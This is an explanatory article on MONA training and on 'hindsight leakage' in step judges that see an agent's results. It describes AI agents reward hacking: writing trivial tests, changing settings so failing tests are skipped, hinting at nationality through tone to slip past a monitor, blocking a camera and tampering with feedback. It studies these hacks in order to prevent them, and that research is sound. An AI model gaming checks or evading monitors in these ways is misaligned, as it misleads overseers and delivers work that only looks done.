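# Hindsight leakage in judges that see the results of an agent's actions

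## What does a step judge do, and why might results be hidden from it?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task by taking actions in an environment such as a code repository or a web browser. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the agent tries things, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. In chess, the rules determine the reward, but most of the work people want from agents has no such rules, so a human rater or a second language model acts as judge. The judge may rate the finished task or each action along the way. If it rates each action, the developers must decide whether to show it what the action led to. A training method from Google DeepMind deliberately hides these results, even though a judge who sees them might be expected to rate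 better. The reasons have more to do with what an agent learns from the ratings than with how accurate they are.

### The agent loop and the step judge

An agent works in a loop. At each turn, it picks an action based on its history (the task and everything that has happened so far), and the environment returns an observation, which is added to the history. The full record is called a trajectory. For example, suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a function that sorts customer records in the wrong order. The agent edits the file, and the environment confirms the save. The agent then runs the project's tests, and the environment returns a list of results showing two failures. The agent edits the file again, reruns the tests, sees that they all pass and submits its work.

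If the developer rewards only the submission, the faulty first edit gets the same reward as the second edit that fixed it. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that outcome rewards give every action in a trajectory the same credit. A step judge, a person or model that rates one action rather than the finished task, can tell the two edits apart. In the paper's experiments, the judge is a model that answers a yes/no question about an action, such as whether it helped achieve the goal, with a score between 0 and 1.

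How much of what followed the action the judge gets to see is its visible window. Liu and colleagues widened the window by stages. The narrowest one ended with the action itself and left out the observation that came back. They then added that observation, and after it 25%, 50%, 75% and finally all of the remaining trajectory. In the coding case the windows look like this, each row adding to the one above it:

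| Visible window | Judge rating the first edit sees | Judge rating the first test run sees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing after the action | The task, the old file and the proposed change | The edited file and the command that starts the tests |
| The next observation | The confirmation of the save | The list with two failures |
| Some later steps | The first test run and its two failures | The second edit |
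| The whole trajectory | The second edit, the clean test run and the submission | The clean test run and the submission |

Showing a judge the same number of later observations can reveal very different amounts about the result. The observation after an edit shows only that the file was saved, while the one after a test run shows whether the tests passed. If the developer's software combined editing and testing into a single action, the observation after an edit would also show whether the edit passed. A policy such as "show the judge one observation" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much each step includes.

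The window covers only what comes after the rated action. Results of earlier actions are part of the history, so a judge rating the second edit can see the two failures that prompted it. A foresight rating is based only on the history and the action, while a hindsight rating is made after the judge has also seen some or all of the action's results.

### Three training objectives

A rating has no effect until a training method uses it, and methods differ in how far back along the trajectory they carry a reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, the paper that introduced the DeepMind method, set out three objectives. Write $s_i$ for the situation at step $i$, $\pi$ for the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions), $r$ for the reward, $T$ for the last step, and $\gamma$ for a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. Ordinary RL looks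 for a policy that chooses

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big).$$

The first term is the reward for the present action, and the second is the expected sum of all later rewards. An edit therefore gets credit for tests that pass several steps later, and most of the power of RL comes from this. A step judge's ratings are added to the sum, so the agent still learns to take a badly rated step if it leads to a larger reward later. David Lindner, a co-author of the paper, said in an interview with Daniel Filan that "process supervision", a common name for step-level feedback, has drifted towards meaning rewards for individual steps, with the agent still trained to maximise their total.

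Myopic optimization drops the second term:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\, r(s_i,a).$$

This is the same as setting $\gamma$ to zero, so each action is credited only with its own immediate reward. If the only reward comes at submission, this training gives the agent no incentive to edit the file.

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, keeps the short horizon and changes the reward:

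$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\big(r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\big).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for the action, and $r^A$ is the non-myopic approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps the rest of the task. In the coding case, a reviewer might read the proposed edit, expect it to fix the sorting, and give it an approval of 0.8. The agent gets the 0.8 whether the tests then pass or fail.

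*MONA*, a blog post about the paper by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, calls the two sources of long-range behavior "foresight-via-optimization" and "foresight-via-reward". An agent trained by ordinary RL gets its foresight from optimization, which can find plans that no human has thought of. A MONA agent has to get it from the overseer, so training rewards only steps whose use the overseer can see. The agent's skill then depends heavily on the overseer's. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equaled the future reward an optimal policy would collect, MONA's agent would be optimal. They also prove that if approval equaled the future reward a competent expert would collect, the agent would do at least as well as the expert. These guarantees don't extend to real overseers, but the second result explains why the method could beat plain imitation, since recognizing a good step is often easier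 than thinking of one.

### Hacks that take one step and hacks that take several

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking occurs when an agent achieves a high reward in a way that the system's designer would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, the agent receives a high reward for one undesired action. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for the total reward.

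A coding agent that must pass ten known tests can write a function with a special case for each of the ten inputs. This is a single-step hack, and everything wrong with it is visible in that one action. If the agent also writes the tests, it can first write ten trivial ones and then a worthless function that passes them. The hack needs both steps, since the trivial tests earn little without the code and the worthless code would fail proper tests.

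MONA does not prevent hacks in which a single action earns more than it should, such as the special-casing function or flattery of the person giving the ratings. Farquhar and colleagues bet that these hacks are the lesser problem, because a single action leaves the agent fewer ways to mislead a judge. Over many steps, an agent can reach situations that no human has met before, and its early actions can spoil the evidence a judge uses to rate later ones. Their argument is pragmatic, and it holds only if developers keep each step small enough to evaluate.

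Agents have already pursued hacks over many steps. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that run for hours, documents several exploit attempts that took 30 to 40 steps or more. Agents tried some exploit on 15 of the 20 audited tasks. None of the attempts earned reward, so strictly they do not meet the definition, and their length alone does not show that the steps depended on one another.

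### The comparison between ordinary RL and MONA

The main experiment in the MONA paper uses the case of the self-written tests as a training environment. The agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, reads a short programming problem and writes ten tests for it. A second copy of the model rates each test for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem the tests cover. The agent then writes the code, and its reward is the share of its own tests that the code passes, minus a small penalty for length. The test-writing reward counts for a tenth as much as the code reward.

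In an invented example, the judge rates thorough tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, and the agent's code passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. With ratings weighted by 0.1 and the length penalty left out, the thorough route totals 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79 and the trivial route 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08. Ordinary RL therefore favors the trivial route, while MONA favors the thorough one because it compares only 0.09 with 0.08 when it trains the first step.

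After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary RL typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a problem that asked for a sorted list, it tested only a list already in order, then submitted a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called the sorting function instead. Across ten training runs per method, ordinary RL reached a higher measured reward, but MONA scored higher on held-out tests that neither agent had written.

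Both methods used the same step rewards and differed only in whether training carried the reward for the code back to the writing of the tests. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of myopic optimization, but it is a weaker test of the judge. Filan asked Lindner why a MONA agent would not write trivial tests anyway, since they are correct and the rater was instructed to reward only correctness. Lindner replied that if good and trivial tests earned the same reward, training would favour neither and the model's initial habits would decide. He thought the rater had in fact slightly favoured fuller tests, which he considered realistic because a human who cannot evaluate tests properly would still find ten identical ones odd. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The result therefore shows that MONA removes the later reward for a setup step, but whether the agent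 then avoids the step depends on the judge rating it at least slightly below the honest alternative, or on the agent not being inclined to take it in the first place.

The setting is also artificial. The model was already too good at such problems for training to show any improvement, so the researchers told the agent it was a bad programmer. Lindner said nobody would build a coding agent this way.

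Two other environments showed the same pattern. In the loan environment, a language model summarizes a loan application under a monitor that penalizes any mention of nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant from the summary alone. In the loan data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it in only 70% of cases. The agent trained with ordinary RL scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and the monitor rarely penalized it because it had learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. The MONA agent scored about as well as cash flow allows. In the camera environment, a simple agent on a grid is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can push a box in front of the camera that watches the hole and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports a reward-hacking rate of 91.5% under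 ordinary RL and 0.0% under MONA. Those figures come from data that the DeepMind team released, so they quantify the original result but don't independently replicate it.

### The rule against observed consequences

In all of these main experiments, the judge of the first step did not see how the second step turned out. The test rater never learned whether the code passed, and the monitor never learned whether the loan decision was right. Farquhar and colleagues make this a condition of the method, writing that approval "should not depend on direct observations of the consequences of the agent's action".

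Under this condition, the overseer can be a person, a trained reward model or a hand-written formula. It can read the agent's own explanation of why the step is a good idea, hold a forecasting tournament, or commission research on what the action is likely to cause. For the coding agent, a reviewer may spend all day working out whether the edit will pass the tests, but may not look up whether it did. The condition also excludes a popular shortcut, in which developers generate step ratings automatically by working backwards from which attempts succeeded.

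Results may be hidden from the judge because real-world feedback would bring back reward hacking. Under MONA, a strategy that works for reasons the overseer cannot follow earns no extra approval, so the agent has no incentive to learn it. This protection requires approval to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer beforehand. Once approval depends on outcomes, a step can earn a high rating because it worked, even if no one understands how. Farquhar and colleagues support the argument with a theorem about which future states an agent has an incentive to control, and with an experiment on the loan task in which hacking returned once approval depended on outcomes.

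Hiding results from the judge can make an agent perform worse, because an agent that learns only what its overseer can appreciate in advance will miss excellent strategies that baffle the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. (Filan, who follows computer Go, was not convinced, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and a strong enough judge might have approved it.) Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought the lost performance outweighed the benefit, since a hack could do only limited harm and developers could usually notice it and correct the reward. They advised better monitoring first, except where a developer cannot tolerate even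 rare disguised failures and does not trust the monitor to catch them all, because an agent trained by ordinary RL against a weak monitor may learn to get past it. This advice assumes that people can still catch most hacks. A year later, the *SWE-Marathon* audit found attempts on most tasks but no successful exploit, which may weaken that assumption but does not refute it.

Hindsight leakage is the dependence of a step rating on results that the designers meant the rating to exclude, and it arises when the judge can see those results. It is a narrower notion than the one Lindner described to Filan, in which outcome reward ends up "leaking into the approval feedback" because an overseer imagines a pleasant future and approves of whatever leads there. One can test any step judge for hindsight leakage by holding the history and the action fixed, changing only the displayed result, and checking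 whether the rating changes. The term does not imply that the rating is better or worse. A judge who marks the first edit down after seeing two failed tests may well have become more accurate about that edit, but the change is still leakage if the training was supposed to reward foresight. Where a developer openly rewards results, the same change is ordinary feedback.

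## How does showing a result put outcome reward back into training?

Training adjusts an agent according to the average rating an action earns over many attempts. A foresight judge rates the action before anything has happened, so the average can reflect only the judge's beliefs about the world. When the judge sees the result, its rating varies with that result. The real environment produces the results, so the average comes to reflect how the world works, including the parts the judge does not understand.

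### The gap between the judge's forecast and the environment

Let $s$ be the history, $a$ the action and $o$ whatever the judge sees of the aftermath. A foresight judge pays $J(s,a)$. Assume that it arrives at this number sensibly, by imagining the possible results and weighing how good the action would look after each one. If $\hat P(o\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the judge gives to a result, then

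$$J(s,a)=\sum_o \hat P(o\mid s,a)\,J(s,a,o).$$

A hindsight judge has no need to forecast. It pays $J(s,a,o)$ for the result that occurred, and the environment produces that result with its real probability $P(o\mid s,a)$. Over many attempts the action earns an average of

$$\bar J(s,a)=\sum_o P(o\mid s,a)\,J(s,a,o).$$

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the amount that leaks in:

$$\bar J(s,a)-J(s,a)=\sum_o\big(P(o\mid s,a)-\hat P(o\mid s,a)\big)\,J(s,a,o).$$

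The difference is zero if the judge gives the same rating whatever result it sees, or if its forecast was right. An action that succeeds more often than the judge expected receives more approval than it would have in foresight, whether or not the judge could explain the success. MONA's objective still gives each action only its own reward and approval, and only the content of the approval has changed.

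The formula also shows a limit to hiding results. As a forecaster improves, $\hat P$ approaches $P$, and foresight reward approaches outcome reward even if nobody has looked at a result. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an overseer in the loan task who uses a prediction market to decide on approval. Traders might notice the hints of nationality in a summary and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without learning why it works. Hiding results protects against strategies that nobody consulted can foresee, but training can still reward a hack if a forecaster foresees it and does not report it.

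If the visible window takes in later steps, the average also runs over what the agent itself does next:

$$\bar J^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}\big[J(s,a,o_1,a_2,o_2,\dots)\big].$$

The reward for the first action now depends on the policy $\pi$. As training changes the agent's later behavior, the reward for the same first action can rise or fall, and actions that set up that behavior are rewarded more.

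### A worked example

This example returns to the coding agent with the broken sorting function and uses invented numbers. At step 1 the agent either repairs the function or changes a settings file so that the test program skips the failing tests. At step 2 it runs the tests. The judge does not recognize the setting, and the log reports a pass without mentioning skipped tests.

| | Repair | Settings change |
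|---|---|---|
| Foresight rating | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Rating after "file saved" | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Rating after a passing test run | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rating after a failing test run | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Real chance of a pass | 60% | 100% |
| Average rating once the judge sees the test run | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Showing the judge the first observation makes no difference, because the file saves either way. The test result, however, changes which action scores higher. The repair passes with probability 0.6, so its average score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, while the settings change always passes and averages 0.9. A myopic agent that learned to repair the function under the foresight judge now learns to change the settings.

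If the judge formed its foresight ratings by the weighing described above, the 0.7 implies about a 71% chance that the repair would pass, and the 0.3 implies about a 14% chance for the settings change. The repair loses 0.08 because the judge slightly overestimated its chance of passing. The settings change, which is the hack, gains 0.6 because the judge's estimate for it was much too low. The hack's rating changes more because the judge predicted its result less accurately.

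A judge may also give only partial weight to the result. Let $w$ be the weight on the outcome-driven average and $1-w$ the weight on the foresight rating. The reward is then $0.7-0.08w$ for the repair and $0.3+0.6w$ for the settings change. The two are equal at $w=0.4/0.68$, or about 0.59. Below that weight the agent still prefers the repair, by a margin that shrinks as $w$ grows, and above it the agent prefers the hack. Some leakage can therefore be harmless. The threshold depends on how far apart the foresight ratings were and how badly the judge misjudged the hack, so a developer who has not spotted the hack cannot calculate it.

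The example assumes that a pass persuades the judge. A judge who knew what the setting did could rate the change at 0.1 both before and after seeing the pass. A suspicious judge might treat a pass after a strange edit as a sign of trickery, and its rating would rise less than in the table. The damage is greatest when the judge can understand the result but not the action.

Suppose the agent also chooses which tests to run at step 2, and now runs only one test, which was already passing before the first edit. That test passes whatever the first edit did. The repair's average rises from 0.62 to 0.9 even though the repair is no better. An edit that does nothing also gets 0.9, but only because of the selective test run that follows it. MONA was meant to avoid rewarding this kind of dependence between steps.

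### When the rating equals the remaining reward

In the extreme case the return to ordinary RL is exact. Policy gradient methods, a large class of RL algorithms, raise or lower the probability of each action in proportion to a weight $\Psi_i$. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, write the direction of the update as

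$$g=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i}\Psi_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy and the gradient term points towards making action $a_i$ more likely. In ordinary RL, the weight can be the action's own reward plus all the discounted rewards that came after it. In MONA it is $r^I_i+r^A_i$. Suppose a judge watches the rest of the trajectory and sets its approval equal to the rewards that followed:

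$$r^A_i=\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r_j .$$

If the immediate reward is the environment's own, each action now gets the same weight under both methods, so their updates are identical. The training code still uses a one-step horizon and credits each action only with its own rating, so a developer checking that it is myopic would find nothing wrong. Farquhar and colleagues call this case "Recreating RL", put it at the far end of a range of approval schemes, and conclude that MONA then has no benefit.

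The rating only has to match the remaining reward on average, not on every attempt. Schulman and colleagues prove that the weight on an action can depend on the entire trajectory and still yield the gradient of ordinary RL, provided that its average for each situation and action equals the expected total of present and future reward. Subtracting a quantity settled before the action, such as the average score in that situation, does not change this result. A judge that overrates some steps and underrates others therefore restores ordinary RL if its errors cancel, and a distorted version of it otherwise.

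In their training runs, Liu and colleagues subtract the average score of a group of attempts at the same task from the judge's score for an action, halve the difference, and add it to that action's outcome-based weight in the update. This scheme explicitly rewards outcomes, so there was no purely foresight-based reward for hindsight to distort. One setup still came close to the extreme case. When the judge saw the whole trajectory and was asked whether the task would succeed, its scores largely repeated the outcome reward, and actions that changed nothing scored almost as high as actions that completed a subgoal.

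### The same result in a causal diagram

Farquhar and colleagues argue for their condition with a causal influence diagram, a drawing in which arrows show which variables affect which others. It has special nodes for decisions and for utilities, the quantities that training maximizes. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Let $\mathcal U$ be the total utility. Let $\mathcal U_{X_d}$ be the utility that would follow if the variable $X$ took the value it has under some decision $d$, while everything else followed from the decision actually made. An agent with information $\mathbf{pa}$ has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if some $d$ makes a difference under every optimal policy $\pi^*$:

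$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal U_{X_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal U\mid \mathbf{pa}].$$

In plainer terms, the agent's choice can change its utility by way of $X$.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility. A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one system that fits the diagram has it, though others may not. If there is no such path, either the decision cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect any utility, so swapping in $X_d$ leaves the utility unchanged. For any diagram with such a path, they construct a model that has the incentive.

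Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper applies this criterion to training. In the theorem's diagram, $s_i$ means the state that action $a_i$ leads to, one place later than in the formulas for the three training objectives. The theorem states that an agent choosing $a_i$ under MONA has a control incentive on $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, but not on the later states $s_{i+1},\dots,s_T$ or the later rewards $r_{i+1},\dots,r_T$. Under ordinary RL it has a control incentive on every state and reward from step $i$ onwards. The proof consists of reading off the paths. In ordinary RL each later reward $r_j$ is a utility, and the path

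$$a_i\to s_i\to s_{i+1}\to\cdots\to s_j\to r_j$$

passes through every state on the way. In MONA the only utilities for this decision are $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, and the paths to them stop after $s_i$. The action still affects later states, but no arrow leads from those states to anything the agent earns for this action.

Showing the judge a later result adds such an arrow. If the judge sees $s_{i+1}$ before it sets the approval for $a_i$, the diagram gains an arrow from $s_{i+1}$ to $r^A_i$ and with it the path

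$$a_i\to s_i\to s_{i+1}\to r^A_i .$$

By the criterion, showing the judge $s_{i+1}$ gives the agent an incentive to control that state. If the judge sees the final state, the path runs through every state in between, so the incentive extends to those states. If the judge also sees later rewards, such as a displayed test score, the agent has an incentive to control them too, and its incentives are then the same as in ordinary RL. In the worked example, changing the settings is a way to control the state after the test run.

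The criterion covers one decision at a time, so this analysis treats the agent's later actions as fixed responses to the states it encounters. Those responses are also on a path from $a_i$ to the approval, which runs through $s_i$, $a_{i+1}$ and $s_{i+1}$, so the agent gains an incentive to steer its own next action. The original diagram already lets approval depend on $s_i$, the state immediately after the action. Whether it is safe to show the judge $s_i$ depends on how much a single step reveals.

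Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram can't measure how strong an incentive is. It has the same arrow whether the judge lets the test result move its rating by a hundredth or copies the test score. The worked example shows how much the strength matters, because the agent's preference changes only when the weight on the outcome reaches about 0.59. The theorem also doesn't guarantee good behavior when the arrow is missing. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the first step of a hack may happen to look good to the overseer for other reasons, and the agent then needs less planning to complete the hack.

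### Leakage from a judge without bias

The derivation does not require the judge to make a mistake. A judge that reasons perfectly from its evidence should raise its rating when the tests pass, because a pass is evidence that the edit was useful. Under the judge's own forecast $\hat P$, these changes in rating cancel out, since $J(s,a)$ is by construction the average of the later ratings under that forecast. They do not cancel in training because the environment draws the results from $P$ rather than from $\hat P$. Showing the result therefore appears, under the judge's forecast, to make the rating more accurate without biasing it, but in training it biases the agent's reward towards whatever the judge had underestimated.

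For the same reason, telling the judge to rate the decision and ignore the outcome may not stop the leakage. A good result is often evidence about the decision, such as a sign that the agent had noticed something the judge missed. Human judges and language models may also overreact to results, which would add to the leakage, but correcting the overreaction would not remove the leakage that comes from reasonably treating results as evidence.

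Judging actions by their results can reward luck. In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) give the example of Alice, who plays badly in a soccer game that her strong teammate Megan wins for them. A method that credits every action with what came after it reinforces all of Alice's mistakes. Over many games with many teammates, the error disappears because the quality of her teammates doesn't depend on how she plays. Mesnard and colleagues describe this method as unbiased but noisy, so the agent needs a lot of experience to learn from it.

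The repair in the worked example behaves the same way. Each attempt earns 0.9 if the tests happen to pass and 0.2 if they don't. Over 100 attempts, the average will usually fall within about 0.07 of its true value of 0.62. More attempts shrink that error but not the gap of 0.28 between the repair and the settings change, which passes every time because of what it does. Luck can still affect the average when an agent attempts a long task only a few times or when the decisive event is rare. In a large training run, most of the credit that remains after averaging goes to mechanisms that work, whether or not anyone has understood them.

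Researchers have developed ways to remove luck faster, and these help show that luck is a separate problem. Mesnard and colleagues estimate what a player like Alice should have expected given Megan's skill, which became known only during the game, and subtract that from the result. They prove that the subtraction introduces no bias if the hindsight information is independent of the agent's action, given the situation in which it acted. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) works backward from the outcome to estimate how relevant each past decision was to it. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) contends that conditioning on future events solves only part of the skill-and-luck problem. But all of these methods aim to estimate the effect of actions on reward more efficiently. A judge that separated skill from luck perfectly would still give the settings change full credit for passing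 the tests, so it would still deliver outcome reward, with less noise from luck.

### Outcomes that arrive through the labels

In every case so far, the judge reads something that happened after the action. In *What and When to Distill* (2026), for example, a judge model reads an agent's entire attempt and writes a short critique to guide a teacher model. The instructions explicitly require the critique's first sentence to state whether the attempt succeeded. Outcomes can also affect a rating less visibly, through the judge's training data. In that case, the judge sees only the history and the action, but it learned what a good step looks like from labels computed from results.

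The best-known early case in mathematics is *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023). It trains a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, without paying people to label the steps. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, the researchers had a language model finish the solution eight times from that point and compared the final answers with the known one. A "soft" label is the share of completions that end correctly, and a "hard" label is 1 if any of them does. If two of the eight are right, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. The researchers trained the reward model on hard labels, which were easier to fit into standard language-model training.

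A soft label estimates the same kind of quantity as $\bar J^{\pi}$ in the derivation. It averages the outcomes that actually follow a step, except that the completing model takes the later actions instead of the agent. The label includes no judgment of why the step helps. Wang and colleagues note that their definition introduces some noise, and that judging whole solutions by the final answer misgrades those that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Rewarding each step raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on a set of grade-school problems, compared with 81.8% when the reward model scored only whole solutions.

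Wang and colleagues did not aim to reward foresight, so their own use of the model involves no leakage. Leakage would arise if a developer used such a model as the source of approval in MONA, and Farquhar and colleagues cite *Math-Shepherd* among the methods that their condition rules out. The usual check for leakage, which changes the displayed result while holding the history and action fixed, would miss it because the judge is shown no result. To detect it, a developer has to find out where the judge's training labels came from.

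*Future-as-Label* (2026) separates the two routes. It trains a model to forecast real events, removes all later information from the model's input, and computes the reward only from how the events turned out. This may be fine for a forecaster. If its forecasts don't influence the events, there is no path from its decision through the world to its reward, so by the criterion of Everitt and colleagues it has no incentive to control what happens. An agent that edits files and runs tests does have such a path.

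A judge need not be barred from learning from outcomes altogether, since human reviewers also learn what a good edit looks like partly by seeing edits succeed and fail. Everitt and colleagues discuss a recommender system that should attract clicks without manipulating its users' opinions. They propose rewarding it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, and that model could learn from click data. However, the model must predict what the original user would click, without including changes of opinion caused by earlier posts. Farquhar and colleagues regard this recommender as a special case of MONA. Labels from outcomes that the agent's own strategies could not have shaped thus seem less dangerous than labels from its current attempts. A fixed set of old labels gives no direct credit to a newly discovered trick, although the judge may still favor steps that resemble old tricks.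 If the developers keep labeling the agent's new attempts by their outcomes and retraining the judge, each new trick that works will be labeled a success.

Labels of this kind are also harder to interpret for agents than for mathematics. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for their final judgment still became better at locating the first faulty step, but the gains were smaller and less even on agent tasks than in mathematics. The paper's explanation is that a wrong answer in mathematics usually traces back to an invalid step, whereas an agent may fail because it left something out, gathered too little evidence or explored unproductively. When no single step is clearly at fault, a label computed from the outcome assigns credit or blame to steps that had little to do with that outcome.

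## Has multi-step reward hacking returned when approval depended on outcomes?

Multi-step reward hacking returned in one experiment. Farquhar and colleagues reused the loan task, where MONA had kept the agent from using nationality, but made the approval for the first step the outcome itself. The agent then learned to pass nationality on to the loan decision, although training was still myopic. The result fits the mechanism, but it comes from a single two-step task and didn't involve a judge's opinion of the outcome. A later study of learned approval in the camera environment found no hacking, but its training runs were too short for this to be strong evidence.

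### The loan task with a frozen decision-maker

In the loan task, cash flow indicates the rewarded decision 70% of the time, and nationality always indicates it. A correct decision earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that uses only cash flow averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while an agent that knows the nationality can average 1.

In the main experiments, only the monitor that penalized references to nationality rated the summary. To make approval depend on outcomes, the researchers instead gave the summary to a frozen model, which training no longer changes. The frozen model accepted or rejected the applicant, and the reward for its decision became the approval for the summary. Letting a policy play out the rest of an episode like this is called a roll-out.

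A high score suggests that an agent is using nationality but doesn't prove it, so the researchers also changed the nationality in each application and measured the reward again. They left everything else the same, including which decision earned the reward. An agent that relies on cash flow should still score about 0.4. An agent that follows nationality perfectly would drop from 1 to −1, because every changed nationality indicates the wrong decision. In the main experiments, the change greatly reduced the score of the agent trained with ordinary RL and left the MONA agent's score about the same.

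With roll-out approval, the MONA agent's decisions also depended on nationality. The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model responded to that tone. The agent still received the reward for a correct decision in its own second step, so once the tone conveyed nationality, training presumably taught the agent to respond to it too.

The roll-out replaced the monitor, so the agent also escaped the monitor's penalty. This probably matters little. In one experiment with ordinary RL, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty and so rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still conveyed it through tone instead of stating it in the text.

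The comparison is harder to interpret because the monitor did not rate whether a summary would help anyone decide. The experiment therefore compares approval that gives no credit for usefulness with approval that rewards the actual result. A closer comparison would have used a rater that predicted how useful each summary would be without seeing the decision. That would show whether hacking returns only when approval depends on the observed outcome, or whenever summaries earn credit for being useful.

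### Why freezing the second model did not remove the incentive

Let $\pi_0$ be the frozen model's policy. The average approval for a summary $a_1$ is then

$$r^A(s_1,a_1)=\mathbb{E}_{P,\pi_0}\big[r(s_2,a_2)\big],\qquad a_2\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_2),$$

where $s_2$ contains the summary. Under ordinary RL, the agent's own policy $\pi$ takes the place of $\pi_0$ and changes as training proceeds. Freezing the second model therefore prevents the agent from working out a private code with its later self. But the frozen model has habits of its own, such as rejecting applicants whose summaries sound doubtful, and the agent can learn to exploit these like any other regularity in its environment. In the causal diagram, a path still runs from the summary through the frozen model's decision to the reward, and from there to the approval.

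MONA guarantees that an agent can do at least as well as the expert behind its approval. Here the expert is the frozen model, so the agent can score at least as high as that model on the measured reward, which in the loan task favors using nationality. When approval comes from measured outcomes, the property that makes MONA capable therefore also pushes the agent towards the hack.

It is less clear that this hack is "multi-step" in the sense MONA was designed for. In an appendix, Farquhar and colleagues examine how much the hacks in their main loan experiment depended on coordination between the two steps. They gave each trained agent's summaries to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash model and compared its score $R_{\text{frozen}}$ with the agent's own score $R_{\text{agent}}$:

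$$\text{learned decision advantage}=\frac{R_{\text{agent}}-R_{\text{frozen}}}{R_{\text{agent}}}.$$

An advantage near zero means that the frozen model decides about as well from the summaries as the agent does. The MONA agent had an advantage of about 50%, so if it scored 0.4, the frozen model would have scored about 0.2 from the same summaries. The MONA agent wrote neutral summaries and learned to make good decisions from them. The ordinary RL agent's advantage started low and rose to about the same level as MONA's by the end of training. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the ordinary RL agent first learned to write summaries that swayed an untrained reader, which they call a "single-step" hack, and later found a better code that it could read more easily than the frozen model could, which they call a "multi-step" hack.

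The two agents thus reached similar values for opposite reasons, and the nationality intervention is needed to tell them apart. In the appendix's terms, the hack in the roll-out experiment resembles the early strategy, because the summaries worked on a model that had never adapted to them. The hack still needs both a slanted summary and a decision that follows it, and a lender would want neither form of the hack. But the experiment does not show an agent coordinating with its own later steps under outcome-based approval. When a judge sees those later steps, its rating depends on $\pi$, so the formula predicts an incentive to coordinate. The roll-out experiment was set up to exclude that dependence.

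### The contrast with decoupled approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe the frozen roll-out as conceptually related to decoupled approval, an earlier DeepMind method that also trains an agent myopically on approval. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses agents that interfere with their feedback channel, for example by pressing a button that raises every rating. The method draws two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one, the overseer rates the other, and training uses only that rating.

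Let $k$ be the action the overseer rates, $\delta(s,k)$ the true approval for it, and $c$ the distortion that the executed action causes. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

The distortion drops out because it is independent of $k$ and the gradient term averages to zero. The agent therefore earns nothing by pressing the button. The proof assumes that the distortion adds the same amount to every rating the overseer might give in that situation, but Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering don't work this way.

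Decoupled approval was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent gathers apples. The distance between movable blocks encodes the agent's rating, so the agent can change the rating by moving them. Ordinary RL tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes. Myopic training on approval for the executed action reduced this to 18% with a policy gradient method and 26% with Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action. Decoupling reduced these rates further, to 6% and 12%, compared with 6% for an agent whose feedback could not be altered. The myopic agents without decoupling moved blocks they came across on the way to the apples but did not seek them out. This supports MONA's claim that myopic training removes the incentive to set up a later hack but not the incentive to take one that is immediately available.

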